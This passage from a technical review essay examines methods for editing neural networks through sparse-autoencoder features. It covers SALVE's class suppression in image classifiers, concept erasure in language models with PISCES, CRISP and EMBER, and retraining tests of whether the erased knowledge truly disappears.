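The line reaches zero at $\alpha = z_i/R_i$, which is the analytical estimate of the threshold. Its reciprocal, $R_i/z_i$, is an average of the $|c_j|$, weighted by how much each neuron contributes to the logit. A low threshold therefore means most of the evidence for the class comes through neurons that weigh heavily in the feature's direction. Flovik calculates the estimate only for images where $z_i$ and $R_i$ are both positive, and also solves the exact equation numerically.

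The two can differ widely. In a constructed example with three neurons, let $x = (2, 1, 1)$, $w = (1.5, 1, -0.5)$ and $|c| = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. The neurons contribute 3, 1 and −0.5 to the logit, so $z = 3.5$. The logit initially falls at a rate of $R = 2.4 + 0.1 - 0.05 = 2.45$, which gives an estimate of $3.5/2.45 \approx 1.43$.

| $\alpha$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Exact logit | Straight line |
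|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| 1.43 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −8.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −21 |

The exact threshold is 10, seven times the linear estimate. The first neuron's weight is already zero at $\alpha = 1.25$ and cannot go negative, but the linear estimate includes further decreases beyond that point.

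Flovik describes the estimate as a lower bound on the threshold, which is true only under a condition. The exact logit is

$$z'_i(\alpha) = z_i - \alpha R_i + \sum_{j:\ \alpha|c_j| > 1} (\alpha|c_j| - 1)\,w_{ij}x_j$$

The last sum covers the neurons whose weights have reached zero. If this sum never becomes negative before $\alpha = z_i/R_i$, the logit cannot reach zero earlier, so this estimate is a lower bound. In the example, the sum is 0.43 at the estimate.

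The sum can also be negative, when the neurons that reach zero first are ones that lower the class's logit. With the same $x$, $w = (-0.5, 4, -0.5)$ and $|c| = (1, 0.4, 0.1)$, the estimate is 4.55 but the exact threshold is 2.26. The estimate is too high because removing the first neuron can raise the logit by at most 1, while the linear estimate continues that increase after the neuron has reached zero.

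The numerical method searches for the point where the logit changes from positive to negative, and excludes images where this never happens. It would exclude the first example, whose logit falls to zero only when all three weights are removed. The method therefore tends to exclude images that depend little on the feature, which makes the class look more reliant on the feature than it is. The share of excluded images would be worth reporting with the thresholds.

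The classifier changes its answer when a rival class's logit overtakes the correct class's, not when the correct class's logit reaches zero. Suppose a rival class has weights $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$ and neither class has a constant. The rival's logit starts at 2.5, which is 1 below the correct class's, and the edit turns down the rival's neurons too. The two logits meet at $\alpha = 0.67$, where both are 1.87, so the answer changes at less than half of the estimated threshold.

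For this reason, Flovik also measured $\alpha_{50\%}$, the strength at which accuracy on a class falls to 50%. In ResNet-18, $\alpha_{50\%}$ was fairly close to the numerical thresholds, and the estimates were somewhat lower. In the transformer, $\alpha_{50\%}$ was further from the numerical thresholds, and the estimates were far too low.

Flovik suggests two reasons: the transformer represents images in a curved space, and it spreads its logits more evenly across classes. The more even spread could explain why the transformer's answers change long before the correct logit reaches zero. But curvature cannot directly explain the poor estimates, because the last layer is linear in both networks and the line bends only when weights reach zero.

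Flovik's own check supports this. At the numerical thresholds, $1 - \alpha|c_j|$ was mostly positive in ResNet-18 but often negative in the transformer. The ResNet-18 result still leaves some doubt, because the check pools all the neurons and a few can be enough to make the estimate inaccurate. In the first example, only one of the three neurons had reached zero at $\alpha = 1.43$.

### Results across classes, SAEs and networks

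On the photograph with both objects, suppressing the church feature changed the answer from "Church" to "Golf ball", and so did enhancing the golf ball feature. Across the whole test set, as $\alpha$ rose, suppressing the church feature left accuracy on churches steady at first and then lowered it steeply to nearly zero, with little effect on the other classes. Suppressing the other classes' dominant features gave similar curves with different thresholds. Enhancing the golf ball feature did not harm accuracy on golf balls, which was already near perfect and had little room to improve.

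Flovik then trained ten SAEs on ResNet-18's activations from different random starting points. Each learned a different set of latents, but the curves for churches were nearly identical, and the same classes were always the hardest to suppress. Retraining the classifier did change which classes were hardest. With 8 or 16 images in each training batch, moderate values of $\alpha$ suppressed every class, but with 64 or 128, only some classes could be suppressed fully.

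Flovik hypothesises that this happens because large batches produce more entangled features, but didn't measure entanglement. In some of these networks, accuracy on a class fell and then partly recovered at high $\alpha$. This may be because the constants $b$ determine the prediction once the edit has removed nearly all the weights, so images from a class with a high constant can be classified correctly again.

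The features were less separate on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes on which ResNet-18 reached about 80% accuracy. One latent was active for babies, boys and girls. Another was mainly active for aquarium fish, and suppressing it lowered accuracy on that class. Off-target effects were limited at moderate strengths but grew at higher ones. Steering with the same latent gave almost the same pattern, so Flovik attributes this to the SAE rather than the edit. That seems reasonable, particularly because the SAE used settings chosen for Imagenette.

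### Suppressing a class without its feature

A drop in accuracy on churches is weak evidence about how the network recognises them, because very different edits cause the same drop. Besides SALVE, Flovik tried two other edits. The first adapts ROME's rank-one update to the last layer, taking the activation $k$ from a single photograph of a church and setting the target $v^*$ to that photograph's original logits, with the church logit replaced by −10. The second is steering, which pushes every activation against the feature's direction. Like SALVE, both reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero with little damage to other classes.

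| Edit | Change in the logit of class $i$ |
|---|---|
| SALVE | $-\sum_j \min(1, \alpha\lvert c_j\rvert)\,w_{ij}x_j$ |
| ROME-style update | $(v^*_i - w_i \cdot k)\,(k \cdot x)/\lVert k\rVert^2$ |
| Steering with latent direction $d$ | $-\beta s\,(w_i \cdot d)$, where $s$ is the sign of the latent's mean on the class |
| Lowering one class's constant by $B$ | $-B$ for that class, 0 for the others |

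The ROME-style update uses only one photograph and a number, not a feature. Steering uses the feature's direction, but it changes the logits by the same amounts on every image, so at this layer it is equivalent to changing the constants $b$.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, suppressed classes by changing only those constants. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes, they subtracted 15 from one class's constant. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.20% to zero, while accuracy on the rest rose from 95.53% to 96.14%. They meant this as a warning about accuracy tests, since the activations still contained all the information about the class.

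Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, showed that more demanding tests of the output can fail too. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 to imitate the original network with one class ruled out, which took 6.2 seconds. The resulting network did better than five unlearning methods on a test for detecting whether an image was in the training data, even though its earlier layers were unchanged.

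*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a small vision transformer. The method that came closest to a retrained network in accuracy differed most from it in internal features on the forgotten data.

Another reason to expect suppression to work, whether or not the SAE has explained anything, is that training pushes a classifier's final activations to separate its classes. Flovik chose the church latent because it was so active on churches, and a latent that is active on churches and little else is nearly equivalent to the class label. Finding that the classifier needs it to recognise churches therefore gives little information about which windows, roofs or towers the latent responds to.

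In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) train an SAE with class labels to produce latents of this kind. The SAE can then predict an image's class from its latents and a table linking latents to classes, without a separate classifier. This is convenient for someone who wants to remove a class, but it doesn't explain how the original network recognises that class.

According to Flovik, SALVE's advantages are that its edits are permanent and add no computation when the model runs, that its features apply across images, and that it can measure how much each image relies on them. Flovik does not claim that SALVE suppresses classes better than the two alternatives.

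Editing through a discovered feature has an advantage over the ROME-style update because a latent can represent something other than a class, and a person can say what it represents before making the edit. The edit is also permanent, but that is less of an advantage over steering at this layer, since anyone could make the steering permanent by changing ten constants.

SALVE's effect depends on the image, unlike steering's. But researchers can measure how much the classifier relies on a latent for each image without an edit, because latent $t$ contributes $f_t\,(w_i \cdot d_t)$ to the logit. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) proves that several methods of scoring a concept's importance are optimal at this layer by three common measures. One of these methods multiplies the gradient by the latent's strength, which gives exactly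 this contribution.

### Shared neurons, lost signs and scale

The formula for $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ does not include the latent's strength. An image on which the church latent is zero can still have a threshold, because other features may use the same neurons. The threshold therefore measures reliance on those neurons. This brings back the problem of polysemantic neurons, which SAEs are meant to solve. The small off-target effects on Imagenette suggest that its classes share few important neurons, but a network with more classes may have to share more.

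Taking the absolute value of $c_j$ also discards sign information, so the edit can move a logit in the opposite direction from removing the feature. In the first example, where the logit was 3.5, a latent with strength 1 and direction $(-0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ would contribute $-1.2 + 0.1 - 0.05 = -1.15$ to the logit, and ablating it would raise the logit to 4.65. SALVE's suppression at $\alpha = 0.5$ would instead lower the logit to about 2.28, the same value it would give if the first entry were $+0.8$.

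The scale of $\alpha$ is a more practical problem. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) both fix the length of each decoder direction at one, as is usual. Neither the code nor the loss in Flovik's appendix does this. If a direction doubles in length while its latent halves in strength, the SAE's reconstruction stays the same but every threshold halves. In the first example, the estimate would fall from 1.43 to 0.71 and the exact threshold from 10 to 5, although the classifier has not changed.

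Differences in threshold between classes may therefore partly reflect the lengths of their decoder directions. The ten SAEs suggest that these lengths are stable across runs with the same settings, but they may still differ between classes. Comparing the two networks is harder because the transformer's SAE used a sparsity penalty ten times as large. Reporting $\alpha$ multiplied by the length of the direction would remove the problem.

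A threshold can depend on the dictionary even when scale is not an issue. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer language models with each latent to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents with many similar decoder directions tended to need less steering, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546. SALVE uses a different kind of edit, but its thresholds may also reflect the dictionary as well as what the network relies on.

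### The tower feature as a test

The tower feature is a more informative test because its proposed meaning isn't a class label and the obvious prediction, that accuracy would fall most on churches, was wrong. Besides the drop in accuracy on petrol pumps, Flovik found that the feature had the opposite effect on chain saws. One would not predict this pattern from the label "church" or from an edit aimed at one class's constant.

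The steady accuracy on churches is evidence against the idea that the classifier needs towers, but the church logit may have dropped by several points on many photographs without another class overtaking it, especially if the dominant church feature still supplied most of the evidence. Measuring the gap between the church logit and the runner-up before and after the edit would settle this. Suppressing the tower feature after weakening the church feature would show whether one had been compensating for the other.

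The drop for petrol pumps has at least two possible explanations. The latent may respond to tall, upright objects in general, in which case "tower" is too narrow a name. Or it may be inactive on petrol pumps but share neurons with a feature that matters for recognising them. Ordinary ablation can distinguish between these, because subtracting $f_t\,d_t$ has no effect on an image for which the latent's strength is zero, whereas SALVE turns down the neurons either way.

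The result for chain saws is ambiguous too. The last layer may weight the tower direction negatively for chain saws. Or the chain saw logit may hardly change, and the class may gain or lose images only because the edit changes another class's logit. Zheng and colleagues saw this kind of effect when suppressing one class slightly improved accuracy on the others.

The sign of $w_i \cdot d_t$ would show whether the tower direction itself counts for or against each class. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) measures a feature's importance at this layer by the average size of its contributions, ignoring their sign. That measure would show that a feature matters to both petrol pumps and chain saws, but not that it counts for one class and against the other.

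A follow-up could predict a latent's effect from the weights and then check the prediction by ablation, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does in language models. In a classifier's last layer, the predicted change in each logit is exact, so confirming it would only show that the code works. The predictions worth testing are about new photographs. If "tower" is the right name, ablating the latent should lower the church logit more for churches with towers than for churches without them. For petrol pumps, the effect should depend on whether the picture contains something tall.

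The follow-up also needs control edits, which the tower experiment lacked. One option is to shuffle the $|c_j|$ values among the 512 neurons, so the multipliers stay the same but apply to different neurons. Another is to use the directions of other latents, rescaled to the same length, which is a harder comparison because real latents may concentrate on important neurons.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) is a good example of this kind of comparison in language models. It tests latents at a range of strengths, compares the resulting damage with that from matched random directions, and reports confidence intervals. It also sets a rule in advance for what counts as a change in a latent's behaviour, and applies that rule to all 50 latents studied.

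Finally, someone would have to look for the tower feature in other SAEs. Flovik tested dominant features across ten runs, and these are easy to find again because they follow the classes. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, note that latents can vary substantially between runs, so a tower feature may not appear in every run.

Flovik acknowledges that the study covers simple datasets and edits only the last layer, and proposes extending the method to deeper ones.

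## Removing a concept from a language model's weights through its features

SALVE's target weights were easy to find because a classifier's last layer has a separate row of weights for each class. A language model has no such row for a concept like golf or Harry Potter, and its knowledge of the concept may be spread over many layers, so removing it requires first working out which weights to change. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that picks out SAE latents that represent a concept, finds the weights that produce them, and rewrites those weights.

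If the model relies on these latents to talk about golf, the edited model should fail questions about golf and still answer questions about tennis. "Erasure" implies a stronger claim, that the knowledge is no longer anywhere in the weights. The edited model could behave this way even if its weights still contain knowledge about golf.

### Reading weights with an SAE trained on activations

PISCES edits the same kind of matrix as ROME, the second one in a layer's feed-forward part. This matrix holds one vector $v_i$ for each neuron, and the layer's output is

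$$\sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $a_i$ is neuron $i$'s activation on the current token.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues took SAEs that other researchers had trained on these outputs and applied them to each $v_i$ separately. They justify this by pointing out that every output is a weighted sum of the $v_i$. They treat the encoder as a single matrix, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding up the results:

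$$W_{\text{enc}} \sum_i a_i v_i = \sum_i a_i\,(W_{\text{enc}} v_i)$$

Suppose a golf latent has a value of 3 on one neuron's weight vector and 0 on another's, and the neurons' activations are 2 and 5. The latent's value on the output is then 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6, all from the first neuron. The latent's values on the weight vectors therefore show which neurons can raise it.

The argument has two gaps. During training, these SAEs set weak readings to zero, and the equation holds only before that step. The SAEs also learned to reconstruct sums of thousands of vectors, so they may do worse on a single one.

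A later experiment suggests that such gaps can matter, because an SAE can reconstruct a set of weights fairly well and still miss the features an editor needs. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) applied an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B's early activations to the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. Those activations are a sum that includes the embeddings, and the SAE captured 74% of the embeddings' variance. Yet it had usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it had features for themes such as magic and witchcraft but none for names like Hogwarts and Dumbledore.

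### Choosing latents by the words they promote

To find a concept's latents, PISCES uses vocabulary projection, the calculation behind Arad and colleagues' lists of promoted tokens. It multiplies a latent's decoder direction $d$ by $W_U$, the matrix that gives each token its score:

$$u = W_U\, d$$

The highest scores in $u$ belong to the tokens that the direction promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses.

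*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared descriptions based on this list with ones based on the texts that most activate a feature. The two can differ in useful ways. For example, one feature was most active on text about business competition but promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

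To test the descriptions, they amplified the described feature and two random ones, then asked a language model which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For latents in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the language model chose correctly 56.5% of the time with descriptions from vocabulary projection and 49.2% with descriptions from activating texts. Descriptions from activating texts were better for predicting which inputs would activate a feature.

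Vocabulary projection suits an editor who wants to change what a model writes. But it is calculated from the weights without intervening on the model, and it ignores whatever later layers do to the direction. It works worst in early layers, because many later layers can still change the direction, and it cannot describe a feature that has no natural expression in words.

PISCES combines the projection with human judgement. To find latents for the culture of Greece, the researchers ranked the words in the concept's Wikipedia article by distinctiveness and chose "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". A program added variants such as "Athenian" and "Griechenland", then searched every layer for latents whose top tokens overlapped with this set. The researchers kept a latent whose top tokens were all forms of "Greek" and rejected one that also promoted "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians".

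Finally, they discarded any latent whose removal clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is sensible for a practical tool, but it makes the specificity results less informative as a test. A latent used for both golf and general knowledge would be evidence against a separate golf feature, and this step excludes such latents before the test.

### From coefficients to new weights

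Let $c_{if}$ be the reading of latent $f$ on vector $v_i$, and let $\hat{c}_f$ be its highest reading on any vector in the layer. PISCES edits a vector if

$$c_{if} \ge \tau\, \hat{c}_f$$

for at least one of the chosen latents. The threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means editing more vectors. The method then replaces each reading that passed the threshold with

$$c'_{if} = -\mu\, \hat{c}_f$$

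and uses the decoder to build a new vector from all the readings, which takes the place of the old one in the model.

For example, suppose a latent's readings on three vectors are 2, 1.2 and 0.4, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 10$. The first two vectors pass the threshold, and the latent's reading on both becomes −20. At an activation of 0.5, the second neuron added 0.6 units of the latent's direction to the output before the edit, and it subtracts 10 units afterwards. Only 0.6 units of this 10.6-unit change are needed to remove the latent's contribution, and the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

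In the terms used here, this is closer to steering built into the weights than to ablation, which is what Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues call it. They tried values of $\mu$ from 4 to 50, so none of their settings simply removed the latent. One advantage over ordinary steering is that the push occurs only when the edited neurons are active.

A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its vector. If a neuron's activation is usually negative on text about golf, a reading of −20 would make the neuron promote golf, so PISCES uses +20 instead. It also reverses the sign for latents that suppress the concept's words.

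Reconstruction error enters when the decoder builds the new vector. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of $v_i$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

$$v'_i - v_i = \sum_{f} (c'_{if} - c_{if})\, d_f - \varepsilon_i$$

where the sum covers the edited latents. The first term is the intended edit. The second deletes whatever the SAE missed, which could concern any subject. Stevens and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the error back. PISCES limits it by editing as few vectors as possible, because many small errors can add up. This fits a pattern in the results for Gemma, where concepts with more selected latents tended to have lower MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.64). The concept with the most, guns, had 17 latents and kept only 84.9% of the original score.

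### Answers before and after the edit

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including baseball, ancient Rome, uranium and gambling, from chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 50 open-ended questions for each concept and used another language model to grade the answers. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter.

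They compared PISCES with four other methods. RMU fine-tunes a model so that text about the concept produces scrambled activations, and ELM trains a low-rank adapter to steer the model's predictions away from the concept. The other two were the fact editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For each concept, they tried 100 settings of each method and picked the best using separate validation questions. The scores below are percentages of the unedited model's score.

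| Model | Method | Concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
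| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, the differences between PISCES and RMU before retraining were well within the margins of error. On Gemma, PISCES did less damage to similar subjects than any other method.

The loss of answers supports the hypothesis that the model needs these features to express the concept, and the high scores on similar subjects make general damage an unlikely explanation. But the extra push could itself block the answers, as with the subtraction of the toxic persona latent, so setting the readings to zero would better test whether the model needs the features. Two control edits would also help. One would rebuild the same vectors without changing any reading, to isolate the reconstruction error, and the other would push equally hard against unrelated latents.

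Some of the edited Gemma's answers read as if the model could not produce certain words. Asked about the psychoactive compound in cannabis, it wrote about "cannibal". It turned a question about legal gambling into one about "legal grabbing", and when asked about the hole on a golf course, it described the pocket of a pool table. These are only examples, but they are what one would expect from an edit that targets latents based on the words they promote.

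The researchers also tested whether the edit worked better when the latents matched the concept. For each concept in Gemma, they calculated the share of selected latents that represented the concept itself rather than something broader or different. This share had a correlation of −0.72 with the remaining accuracy, so the model tended to give fewer correct answers when the latents matched better. None of the latents selected for uranium matched, because they represented nuclear matters in general, and the model kept 36.8% of its accuracy.

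However, with only eleven concepts, this relationship depends heavily on uranium and pornography, the two for which no latent matched. The published scores show no such relationship among the other nine. The result is good evidence that an edit works poorly when the SAE has no feature for the concept, but much weaker evidence about whether a good match guarantees a good edit.

### Retraining as a test of removal

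A model that no longer answers questions about golf may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two cases. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest, as in the experiment with athletes' sports. The retraining facts contain no information about the test facts, so any answers that return must come from information left in the weights.

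They express the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The rate was at least 88% with three unlearning methods, including RMU, for facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, so most of the information the methods were meant to remove was still in the model.

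Deeb and Roger also checked the retraining test on cases where they knew the answer. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on some of them, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so retraining on some birthdays did not teach it the others. For the opposite case, they taught a model such birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed the answers by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

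High recovery is strong evidence that information survived, but low recovery is weaker evidence that it is gone, because, as Deeb and Roger point out, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues adapted this test to whole concepts. They retrained each edited model on articles and generated text about the concept, after using two automatic filters to remove sentences that might contain answers to the test questions. On Llama, retraining raised accuracy from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level for the model edited with PISCES, and from 8.3% to 93.2% for the model edited with RMU.

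The return to 65.4% is evidence against the claim that the model stored its knowledge of these concepts only in the weights that PISCES edited. If it had, text without the answers could not have restored so many of them. The main caveat is that facts about golf are related to each other, unlike random birthdays, so a model may work out some answers from related text. Retraining a model that had never known the concept would show how many answers can be worked out this way, but such a model would be hard to obtain for golf.

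Recovery may be lower after PISCES for reasons other than the removal of more knowledge. Retraining has to undo the push that the edit put into the weights, which may take longer if the push is larger. Setting the readings to zero would help here too. General damage can also lower recovery. Gemma edited with MEMIT recovered only to 52.1%, about the same as with PISCES, but it had lost over 40% of its MMLU score and may have recovered less because it had become worse at learning.

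The scores for individual concepts in Gemma show that a model can largely stop expressing a concept while still storing much of it. The golf latents all matched the concept, and the edit cut accuracy to 3.8%, one of the lowest scores, but retraining raised it to 76.9%, one of the highest. The gambling latents matched equally well, but retraining raised accuracy from 10% to only 26.6%.

The choice of retraining text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports cases where the knowledge was restored by sentences that had the same form as the forgotten ones but were about different people or things, and not by text on the same topic in another form. PISCES's retraining used encyclopedia-style prose while its test used questions, so a different text might have recovered more. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied small networks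 in which even unrelated training brought back erased content. The weights tended to move back along the path they had taken during erasure, so random drift alone did not explain the recovery well.

### Training a model to suppress its own features

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also used SAE latents to decide what to remove, but fine-tuning determined how the weights changed. The method needs two sets of text, one about the knowledge to remove and one about related knowledge to keep. For dangerous biology knowledge, the first set was abstracts on expert-level virology and the second was abstracts on general biology.

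CRISP first selects the latents that are active on many more tokens in the first collection than in the second. It then keeps those whose total strength is at least three times as high in the first. This selection uses only observed activations and doesn't require anyone to interpret the latents.

The method then trains a low-rank adapter with three goals: to weaken the selected latents on the target text, to keep activations on the other text close to their original values, and to keep the model fluent near the target subject. The first goal has the loss

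$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[f_i^{(t)} + \lambda\, c_t\big]$$

where $f_i^{(t)}$ is the strength of selected latent $i$ on token $t$, and $c_t$ is the average strength of all the SAE's latents on that token. Because of the second term, training weakens other latents on the target text too.

Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, using the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They tried 200 settings for each method. The results for biology, where random guessing gives 25% accuracy, were as follows:

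| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Unedited | 68.3% | 76.8% | 1.24 |
| Llama | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 0.56 |
| Llama | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma | Unedited | 55.3% | 55.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 0.92 |

CRISP preserved knowledge of ordinary biology much better than RMU in both models. The differences were smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the unedited models scored only 41% and 34% on the hazardous questions. RMU had the better overall score when the researchers removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama. But the overall score is a poor indicator of forgetting, because it combines five measures and is higher in biology for the unedited Llama than for Llama edited with RMU.

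CRISP is a weaker test than PISCES of what the latents do. PISCES calculates its weight changes from the chosen latents, whereas CRISP's training can use any weight change that lowers its loss. The training could lower a latent's activation by moving the same information into a direction that the SAE does not detect. Using the same training to suppress an equal number of unrelated latents would show how much the choice of latents contributes to the result.

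The latents' automatic descriptions may also be unreliable. Most of the latents that CRISP selected for biology had fitting descriptions, such as viral infections or vaccines, but one in Gemma was described as being about flowers and another about financial crises. The flower latent was also active on text about viruses copying their genomes, and the financial crisis latent on text about poisonings and terrorist attacks. Either these latents mix several concepts or their descriptions are incomplete.

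### The same edits under multiple-choice questions

Ashuach and colleagues left open whether the removal would resist attempts to recover the concept. In June 2026, Suslik and colleagues retested CRISP and RMU on 18 concepts, using chat versions of the same two models. They asked each question in two forms, one with four options and one where the model had to write the answer itself.

In the multiple-choice form, the better method depended on the model. CRISP lowered Gemma's accuracy from 73.3% to 32.9%, compared with 43.4% for RMU. RMU did better on Llama, lowering accuracy from 84.4% to 22.8%, compared with 36.9% for CRISP. Retraining on related text raised Llama's accuracy back to 76% for CRISP and 70% for RMU, and Gemma's to about 55% for both.

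Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of this main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions, but they tested it on eight of the concepts. The table shows accuracy on those eight with every method's settings chosen for written answers, the setup closest to the original PISCES experiment.

| Method | Gemma: multiple choice | Gemma: written | Gemma: written, similar subjects | Llama: multiple choice | Llama: written | Llama: written, similar subjects |
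|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.2% | 62.0% | 80.8% | 86.2% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| RMU | 41.5% | 5.8% | 55.0% | 24.2% | 3.5% | 57.5% |
| CRISP | 58.5% | 7.2% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 13.8% | 61.5% |
| PISCES | 66.8% | 14.0% | 60.2% | 76.0% | 11.0% | 65.0% |

In the original experiment, PISCES was slightly better than RMU at removing written answers. In this one, RMU removed more of them in both models, though PISCES still did the least damage to knowledge of similar subjects. The two experiments used different concepts and different rules for choosing settings, so part of the change may be due to how those rules balanced forgetting against damage.

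After PISCES, Llama could write the correct answer to only 11% of the questions but could still pick it from four options 76% of the time. Choosing settings for multiple choice helped, but PISCES still left accuracy at 60.5% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, well above RMU's 43.2% and 25.2%.

Suslik and colleagues explain this by noting that PISCES aims to suppress what a model generates. The way it chooses latents supports this explanation. A multiple-choice question already contains the answer, and the model has to produce only a letter. An edit against latents that promote golf words does little to stop it from writing "B". The model evidently still had much of the knowledge, and the questions revealed it without retraining.

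### Editing the embeddings as well

PISCES changes only the weights of feed-forward layers, and RMU and CRISP also act mainly on these layers. Suslik and colleagues suspected that part of the knowledge that survived these methods was in the token embeddings. They tested this with EMBER, which can be added to any of the other methods.

EMBER takes the embeddings of the tokens in a set of sentences about the concept and a set of neutral ones, and approximates each embedding $e_t$ as a sum of shared directions $z_i$ with coefficients $Y_{i,t}$. It forces each direction to involve only 1% of these tokens. A language model helps to pick out the directions that belong to the concept, and EMBER subtracts their contribution:

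$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of chosen directions and $\delta$ sets the strength. With $\delta = 1$ the edit is a true removal, though larger values often worked better. EMBER subtracts from the original vector instead of rebuilding it, so unlike PISCES, it leaves the reconstruction error in place. EMBER changed at most 86 token embeddings for any concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

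Suslik and colleagues included the kind of control that the PISCES experiment lacked. They added random noise to the embeddings that EMBER edits, scaled to match the size of EMBER's edit to each token. On Llama, EMBER alone lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%, while noise lowered it only to 76.9%. They tuned the overall strength of EMBER and the noise separately, so the final edits may have differed in size, but a gap this large is still good evidence that the direction of the edit mattered.

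Adding EMBER also made the other methods more resistant to retraining. Llama's accuracy after retraining was 70% with RMU alone and 47% with EMBER added. For CRISP, it was 76% alone and 52% with EMBER. The most resistant combination paired EMBER with edits to feed-forward features found by factorising activations. It reduced Llama's accuracy to 29.1%, and retraining raised this to only 35%.

The edits mostly preserved other uses of the same words. After one of the combined edits removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. Incoherent answers were most common for tokens that rarely occur outside the concept. The same pattern appeared with methods that don't change the embeddings, so EMBER was not the only cause.

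These results have two possible explanations. The embeddings may hold some of the knowledge, as Suslik and colleagues argue, or later layers may still hold it but fail to retrieve it because the embedding for "Hogwarts" no longer represents the word in a form they can use. In the second case, retraining on text about Harry Potter would also work less well, since the words in that text would no longer activate the stored facts.

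Restoring the original embeddings after the other edits and the retraining would help to distinguish the two. If most of the answers returned immediately, the facts must have remained in the later layers. The restoration would be easy in Gemma, which uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, so the other copy stays intact. Suslik and colleagues mention copying it back as a way for an attacker to get around the edit.

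## Splitting the weights themselves into parts that can be edited

PISCES had to search for the weights that produce a golf feature, because a feature found in activations does not show which weights create it or use it. Hundreds of neurons may contribute to the golf direction, and any later layer may use it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly argues for studying parameters because a model's activations do not explain the computations behind them.

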